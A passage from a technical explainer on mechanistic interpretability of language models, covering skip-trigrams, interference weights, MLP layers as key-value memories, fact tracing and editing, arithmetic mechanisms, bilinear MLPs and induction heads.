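Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, welcomed the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. Olah uses "skip-trigram" to refer to a pair of entries, one in the QK table and one in the OV table. When several skip-trigrams apply to the same text, they compete for the head's attention, and one with a high score can shut out the rest.

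Olah compared this to proteins, which bind to particular other proteins with greater or lesser affinity. A protein with a higher affinity can block another from binding, but biologists can still describe proteins by their affinities as long as they remember this. Olah thought skip-trigrams remain a good way to understand one-layer models on the same condition.

Olah also wondered whether the critic had read a stronger claim into the paper than it contained. The paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" means that each head works separately from the other heads, not that the skip-trigrams within one head are independent of each other. The paper has a whole section on the separation of heads because many readers had missed it. Still, Olah admitted to not having realised that competition could produce behaviour like this, and planned to add a clarification.

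This reply holds for the tables but not for the list. Anyone with both tables and the softmax can calculate what the two heads do with any text. But the 0 for C in head 1 amounts to "attend to C unless B is present", which we can only know by also looking at B's entry.

The critic thought a parameter was understandable only if one could tell its role without studying the other parameters or the data. By that standard, the paper was wrong to say that "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". Olah and his coauthors seem to have meant only that every number now concerns tokens a person can read. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much a person should be able to learn from a single entry.

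### Does understanding a model require its data?

The post ended with a broader doubt about any attempt to understand models without reference to the texts they process. Its example is a hypothetical head that suggests related nouns in news articles. The same nouns also occur in Python code, where the suggestions would be useless, so the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing when it attends to them. If a noun has an attention score of 3, a keyword has a score of 8, and there are no other tokens, the noun's attention weight is 0.007. Someone who read the head's skip-trigrams from the tables would see nouns promoting nouns and could easily miss that the head has almost no effect in Python files.

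Olah agreed that researchers should use data, just as anyone reverse-engineering an ordinary program would want to watch it run. Researchers also need data to identify some skip-trigrams as mistakes. The weights alone don't distinguish the correct "keep ... in mind" from the mistaken "keep ... in bay", because the model implements both.

But Olah's main interest was whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and an explanation that depends on particular data may fail on such inputs. In the early days of Anthropic, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Olah quickly found interesting patterns and began to form a partial explanation, but it failed on the full range of training text. The components that had seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, which were often their main function. Olah called this a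 very casual investigation and suspected that superposition was the cause.

In the protein analogy, we could write a table of all the affinities or a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is shorter, but only the table lets us predict what happens when two proteins meet for the first time. We can also derive the list from the table if we know which proteins are actually present.

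For the four-string model, a good short description of its behaviour on its own data is "T for A with C or B with D, otherwise F". This doesn't cover the text CQ, which never occurs in the language. The tables show that CQ gives a tie, because without an A or a B both heads attend to C, and one adds 4 to T while the other adds 4 to F. But the tables are harder to read, and they don't show that A and B never occur together.

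The arithmetic example is good evidence against relying on a narrow set of texts, but it doesn't show that data is unnecessary. Olah reluctantly accepted that parts of an explanation could depend on the entire training distribution. The remaining disagreement is about how much can be explained from the weights alone.

Some behaviour can be read directly from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) estimates from the parameters alone how strongly each attention head implements a given operation. In tests of 20 operations in six language models, the estimates correlated with what the heads wrote when the models ran, and the heads identified this way had a causal effect on the predictions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) searches each MLP neuron's weights for directions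 that have an extreme effect on a few tokens and little effect on the rest. In head-to-head comparisons, neuron descriptions built from these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on when the neurons were active. Both methods look for strong connections to tokens, which raises the question of whether the model uses the strong connections in its weights.

### Interference weights

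It may not be. Take the earlier toy network that fits three features into two dimensions. The virtual weights between its features are the entries of

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network only has to copy each feature, so only the diagonal entries are useful. The off-diagonal entries come only from superposition, and Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. A researcher who had found all the right features would still see these weights when multiplying out the matrices.

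Their 2025 note gives two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight the model would have if it didn't need to compress anything. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The first requires knowing the ideal weights, which we only do in toy models. The second can be measured in any model, but it has a drawback.

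Olah and colleagues trained networks to imitate a known sparse set of connections among 128 features, while forcing everything through 16 dimensions. Some interference weights were as large as real ones, so ignoring small weights wouldn't remove them. In a simpler toy model, they compared two training runs with different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, whereas the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

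They then tried several quick ways to tell the two apart, including the size of the weight and how often the two features it connects are active together. They asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary findings, but *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since reproduced the main patterns, after freezing the matrix that compresses the features. Arora and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a ranking of the virtual weights, training it so that the network would still work when only the top-ranked weights were kept, however many that was. This ranking beat all the quick methods. Keeping only the top-ranked weights even gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, as we would expect if some of the others do harm.

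Learning a ranking like this requires data, as do most of the methods that need little compute. One of them multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset, so the method no longer relies on the weights alone.

### One model written out in full

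In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic became the first to identify a specific interference weight in a trained transformer and measure the harm it does. They reported the work in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a one-layer model on English text and code, with four attention heads, an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so they could multiply its matrices together exactly.

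They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are 5,120 possible inputs:

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
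| Inputs to logits through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Inputs to features through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Attention scores (QK) | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |
| Total | | 331.4 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters. The expanded model has over 100 times as many because each pair has its own number, whereas all pairs in the original share the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. If we add back the transcoder's error at each token, the expanded model computes exactly the same logits as the original.

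One of the texts is "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three routes to the logits, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who looked for large entries in the table, as Elhage and colleagues did, would conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

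### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ is the vector of what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

This approximates the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that affects only the logit of token $j$, it becomes

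$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of whatever the weight comes from (for a token, 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise). The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains why size can mislead. Suppose one weight of 3 goes to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another weight of 1 goes to a token with a probability of 0.3. When their sources are present, the first has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 and the second of 0.105. The smaller weight is over 20,000 times more effective, because it acts on a token that has a real chance of coming next.

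Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we remove the weight. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, then for the same kind of weight

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

The last term counts only when token $j$ is the right answer, which never happens for the pair "IN" and "utions". Because the weight is positive, the logarithm is negative every time "IN" occurs, so the weight can only make the predictions worse.

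For other weights, the answer depends on the text. For example, for a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3, the logarithm is −0.21, so the weight helps if the token comes next more than 21% of the time and does harm if it comes next less often. You can't tell which is the case from the matrices alone. Turner, Wu and Batson used about 537 million tokens of text to measure effectiveness and a billion to measure helpfulness, so on this point their study supports the critic of the 2021 claims.

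Sorting the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list than sorting by size. "T" comes first, "E" second, and all the top entries are capital letters that could continue a word. "utions" drops to about a thousandth of the top entries' effectiveness.

The largest weights sometimes show what a feature responds to. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But another responds to the ends of words in French and similar languages, and its largest weights go to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain at the top.

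A third feature is active almost only at line breaks in code. Judging by its most effective weights, the attention heads signal that the text is code, and strong negative weights from other kinds of blank space switch the feature off everywhere except at line breaks. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the position signal also arrives through the attention heads with the opposite sign and the two nearly cancel, so these weights are poor evidence that the feature tracks position.

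### How many weights are left

If most virtual weights were interference, one could delete them and read the few that remained. Turner, Wu and Batson deleted the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, where the full model scored 3.38 nats:

| Virtual weights kept | Number (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.07 |

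Deleting 70% of the weights barely worsened the predictions, and deleting 85% worsened them by less than 0.1. Deleting weights by size worsened the predictions more at every level. But 15% of the weights is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1% remained, roughly the original number, the predictions became much worse.

A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Many of those had tiny effects, but the clearly helpful ones still came to tens of millions across the model. Keeping only enough weights for 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of them, or 8 million, and 99% would take 13.6%. These last two figures assume that the effects of removing individual weights add up, which may not hold when millions are removed at once.

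So the expansion is exact up to the transcoder's error, but the size of a weight is a poor guide to what it does. Better measures pick out the most important weights fairly well. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Lower in the ranking, helpful and harmful weights are mixed.

Turner, Wu and Batson attribute the number of weights left over to the choice of parts. Tokens might fall into groups, such as languages or parts of speech, and a few simple connections between groups could then replace thousands between single tokens. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet found such a description of this model. The transcoder is also imperfect, and the model was still improving when its training ended. Neither problem affects the "utions" case, which involves only tokens and was measured on the model as it is.

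Individual weights are easier to describe in models trained to have few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* removed single MLP weights and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. To pass a test on new text, the rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect without simply applying everywhere. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even in the sparse models, most weights had no short description that held up across the training data.

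Large models have too many virtual weights to test one by one. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues suspect that a full account may need billions of features. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt.

They also think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, since these weights don't help the model, but they aren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A weight that has no effect on ordinary text may have a large effect on text written to exploit it. Deleting such weights gives a clearer account of the model on its training data, but may hide how it behaves on the unusual inputs that Olah wanted to understand.

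## What do MLP layers compute?

Turner, Wu and Batson could only write out their tiny model after replacing its MLP layer with a transcoder. But an MLP layer also has an exact description in terms of its own neurons. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. For a normalised input $u$, the layer's output is

$$m = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \phi(w_i^\top u + b_i)\, v_i$$

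Here $w_i$ is the neuron's input direction and $v_i$ is its output direction. A gated MLP computes the coefficient of $v_i$ differently, but the sum has the same form.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call $w_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. Their formula, which leaves out the constants, is almost the same as that of a neural memory, an earlier design that stores pairs of keys and values. The only difference is that a neural memory uses a softmax in place of $\phi$. Small numbers show what this changes:

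| Neuron | Score | With ReLU | With softmax | With softmax, after adding a neuron with score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.705 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.089 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.012 |

With the ReLU, the extra neuron has no effect on the other three. Neurons in an MLP layer therefore don't affect one another's activations, and if no key matches, the layer can add almost nothing. Another difference is that an attention head computes its keys and values from the text, whereas those of an MLP layer are fixed after training.

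In this sense an MLP layer is exactly a key-value memory, even if its weights are random. The identity does not show whether a trained key responds to a pattern that people would recognise, or whether one neuron stores one fact.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. Most patterns in the lower layers were about wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts that end in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron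 responded to texts about television programmes.

Keys therefore respond to recognisable patterns, at least in the texts that activate them most. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so a key usually responds to more than one. The study also didn't include a model with random weights as a control. Heap and colleagues later showed that such models can have parts that are just as easy to describe.

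The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the next token in the text that most activated the neuron. The tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron. This can happen because the layer sums its neurons' memories. For example, if one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and 2 to "Rome", and another adds 3 to "Madrid" and 2 to "Rome", then "Rome" has the highest total, 4, although it is neither neuron's top token. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

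More recent work suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work implied. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. This is consistent with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama in 2026. Neither result requires each neuron to store a single fact.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

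If single neurons don't hold facts, perhaps whole layers do. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
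2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the answer.

They tried this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

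To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which changes a single $W_{\text{out}}$. Here "key" has a different meaning. It is the vector $k$ of all the layer's neuron activations, and the matrix as a whole maps it to a value $W_{\text{out}} k$. Suppose the model should place the Space Needle in Paris. The researchers compute the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle", search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", and set

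$$\hat{W} = W_{\text{out}} + \Lambda\, (C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_{\text{out}} k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. On a harder set of false statements, the edits carried over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects, while competing methods achieved only one of these. These results show that a fact can be written into a single MLP layer. They are weaker evidence that the model had stored "Seattle" there, because the search chose $v_*$ to produce "Paris" regardless of what the layer did before.

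### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at a layer and how much a ROME edit there raised the probability of the new answer.

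At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. They then tried to predict the success of an edit statistically:

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from failures in that one layer. This may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It did best on an artificial goal that used the same noisy input as tracing itself.

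Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where information about a fact travels during a forward pass, but they distinguish this from where an edit can override it. Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there, because editing other layers would have worked too.

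### Knowledge neurons and grammar

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed an even more specific claim in 2022, that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact, after finding that switching such neurons off made the right answer less likely. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In the encoder BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in every pair of a plural word and a noun that they tested.

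The method localised facts and grammar to about the same degree and in the same upper layers, so it doesn't pick out anything special about facts. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. The word isn't plural, but it often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron's effect seems to depend on which words occur together rather than on a rule of grammar. Switching neurons off also had small effects, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

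Niu and colleagues then tested ROME with questions that anyone who knew the new fact could answer. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge.

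Whether this follows depends on what "knowledge" means. ROME computes its key from particular words, so "tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache". A phone book sorted by name stores numbers even though it can't be searched by number. We should expect these failures from a lookup that runs in one direction from one wording. They count against the view that a model stores each fact in one place and retrieves it from there for every related question.

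### Fact Finding

None of these experiments explains how the weights turn a name into a fact. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this in a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, on which the Michael Jordan example in Sanderson and Sun's tutorial is based. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, the narrow task of identifying whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

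The model was first reduced to the parts needed to identify an athlete's sport. For athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, five MLP layers were enough. The input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output was a direction for each sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

The layers have to combine the two names, since knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. The simplest idea was that each neuron does this alone, for several athletes at once. For example, a neuron could compute

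$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Tim} + \text{Jordan} + \text{Duncan} - 1)$$

where each name is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If every athlete has many such neurons, and each neuron serves a different group of athletes, the mistakes should average out.

The team tested three predictions of this idea, and all three failed:

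- The five layers should work independently. But when the researchers cut the connections between them, the predictions became clearly worse.
- The same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about an athlete. But across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only exception was a pair of years.
- The neurons that write the sport should be the ones that combine the names. But much of the combining had happened before the signal reached them.

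For the last test, the team needed a measure of how far a quantity $E$ combines two names. They took its value for the full name, subtracted the average values for people who share only one of the names, and added the average for people who share neither:

| What the neuron computes | Both names | First name only | Surname only | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both names present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
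| Sum of the two names | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one name present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The combining done by the final neurons' own nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of the total.

The team next proposed that early layers scramble each full name into a unique vector, which later layers then look up. The early layers did break up the simple sum of first name and surname. But if they only scrambled names, a linear classifier should do no better than guessing the sport until the lookup began. It could already identify the sport from the summed names with about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. The team thinks a weaker version of the idea may be partly true, but found it very hard to test.

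One neuron did have an obvious role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for others, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also responded to "External" in "External links".

The team stopped after about six or seven person-months, having failed at their main goal. They suspect that there was little to find. An athlete's name and sport are mostly unrelated, so a model has to memorise each pair, and memorising involves no meaningful intermediate steps for a researcher to find. In that case, the shortest accurate account of what the five layers do on this task may be the list of athletes and their sports. They advise studying how a model represents facts once it has looked them up, without trying to explain the lookup itself. They can't rule out that someone will find a better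 explanation, and they had fewer facts than there are neurons in one of these layers.

### Two accounts of addition

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models don't seem to do arithmetic by applying a general rule, which would have been easier to explain. The paper studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each type of calculation.

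Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, for example, or to results with a certain remainder. No rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Here is an invented example for 226 − 68 = 158:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
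|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. The account also fits the model's errors. Many rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but they added slightly less to the right answer. However, the researchers had defined the types by hand after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%.

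Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly as a combination of

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

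This places each number on a line and on four circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. On a circle, one can add two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59:

| Period $T$ | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
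| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle, which has period 100, would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 10° moves the answer by about three. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the same error doesn't change the digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they replaced the vector for $a$ in one problem with the vector from another, and measured how much this raised the logit of the other problem's answer. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A vector rebuilt from the nine numbers above raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from nine principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers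 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the model computes the products needed to combine two angles, as in $\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. The two groups looked at different levels, with Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describing what the vectors represent, and Nikankin and colleagues describing when neurons are active and what those neurons write to the residual stream.

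Many of the descriptions translate into each other. A neuron that responds to even results uses the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 uses the circle with period 10. A range such as 150 to 180 corresponds to an arc of the largest circle combined with a position on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with these four periods. When they replaced those inputs with fitted cosine curves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The model could even build the helix for the sum with a bag of heuristics, which would fill the gap in their account.

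The two papers still differ on how to describe the overall computation. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a larger mixture and deny that the models use a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a mathematical algorithm, though they allow that it may be one of several working together. GPT-J got only 80.5% of their sums right, so if it uses an algorithm, it doesn't carry it out reliably.

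Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Lindsey and colleagues, gave a third account. In its attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path found the last digit exactly. For example, if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. These paths resemble the circles with periods 100 and 10, and also a range rule combined with a last-digit rule. But the study used a different model and transcoder features, so the resemblance doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

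All these accounts may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The models in the first two studies represent each of these numbers as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Path expansion can't help us choose between such descriptions, because it stops at an MLP layer. A neuron's response to a sum isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. If two routes contribute 2 and −1 to a neuron, $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, but $\text{ReLU}(2) + \text{ReLU}(-1) = 2$, so there is no single correct way to divide the output between the routes. As *Weight-based Decomposition* notes, this is why researchers have usually treated MLP layers as indivisible units.

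A bilinear MLP, like the one in that paper's model of children's stories, avoids the problem. It is a gated MLP without the function $\psi$, so neuron $i$ computes the product $(a_i^\top x)(c_i^\top x)$. If the input is a sum of two routes, $x = r + s$, the product expands exactly:

$$(a_i^\top r)(c_i^\top r) + (a_i^\top r)(c_i^\top s) + (a_i^\top s)(c_i^\top r) + (a_i^\top s)(c_i^\top s)$$

Each term now belongs to a pair of routes. Suppose $a_i$ detects "Michael", $c_i$ detects "Jordan", and the two names arrive by separate routes. Only one of the four terms is nonzero, and the neuron outputs 1 for the full name and 0 if either name is missing. Two such neurons could compute $\cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$ exactly.

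Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this property to analyse a layer without running it on any data. For a chosen output direction $o$, such as the one that raises a particular logit, we can collect all the neurons into one symmetric matrix:

$$o^\top m = x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k (e_k^\top x)^2, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (o^\top v_i)\,\big(a_i c_i^\top + c_i a_i^\top\big)$$

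The $e_k$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, and the $\lambda_k$ are its eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few input directions account for nearly everything the layer writes along $o$, even if many neurons contribute. For the Michael Jordan neuron, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two name directions, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The result is ½ × 2 − ½ × 0 = 1 for the full name and ½ × ½ − ½ × ½ = 0 for "Michael" alone.

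Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable directions were often enough in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that the directions were easier to interpret when training penalised large weights or added noise.

This exactness applies to one layer at a time. A full transformer still contains the softmax in attention and the division in normalisation, and stacking bilinear layers makes the polynomial grow quickly because each layer can double its degree. Three layers can multiply up to eight readings of the input together, and 36 layers up to about 69 billion. The method also requires a model trained with bilinear layers or converted to them, so it doesn't directly explain how GPT-J adds or how Pythia handles athletes.

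## Do circuits found in small models hold in large ones?

The models that researchers have written out in full are far smaller than the ones people use. Turner, Wu and Batson's model had 2.9 million parameters, while many models today have hundreds of billions. Work on small models is more useful if the same circuits occur in large ones. The best-studied test case is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it functions in a two-layer model without MLP layers, and researchers have since looked for it in models with billions of parameters.

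### The two-layer mechanism

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Take a text that consists of a start marker and the random tokens 58, 12, 77 and 58:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes each token's predecessor into the stream. The vector at 12 now also records that 58 came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the present token, 58, with these records and attends to the position where they match.
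3. The head's OV circuit raises the logit of the token at that position, which is 12.

Suppose that a match has a score of 6, that everything else has a score of 0, and that full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit. At the last position, the head does the following:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Weight | Added to the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
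| 2 | 58 | start | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 12 | 58 | 6 | 0.990 | 4.951 |
| 4 | 77 | 12 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 58 | 77 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

If 12 does come next, the head finds the record of 12 at position 4 and predicts 77, so it can repeat a sequence of any length. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, real induction heads attend to the start marker and do nothing, like the attention sinks described earlier.

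The match comes from K-composition. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, the term that a previous-token head $h_1$ adds to the score of an induction head $h_2$ is

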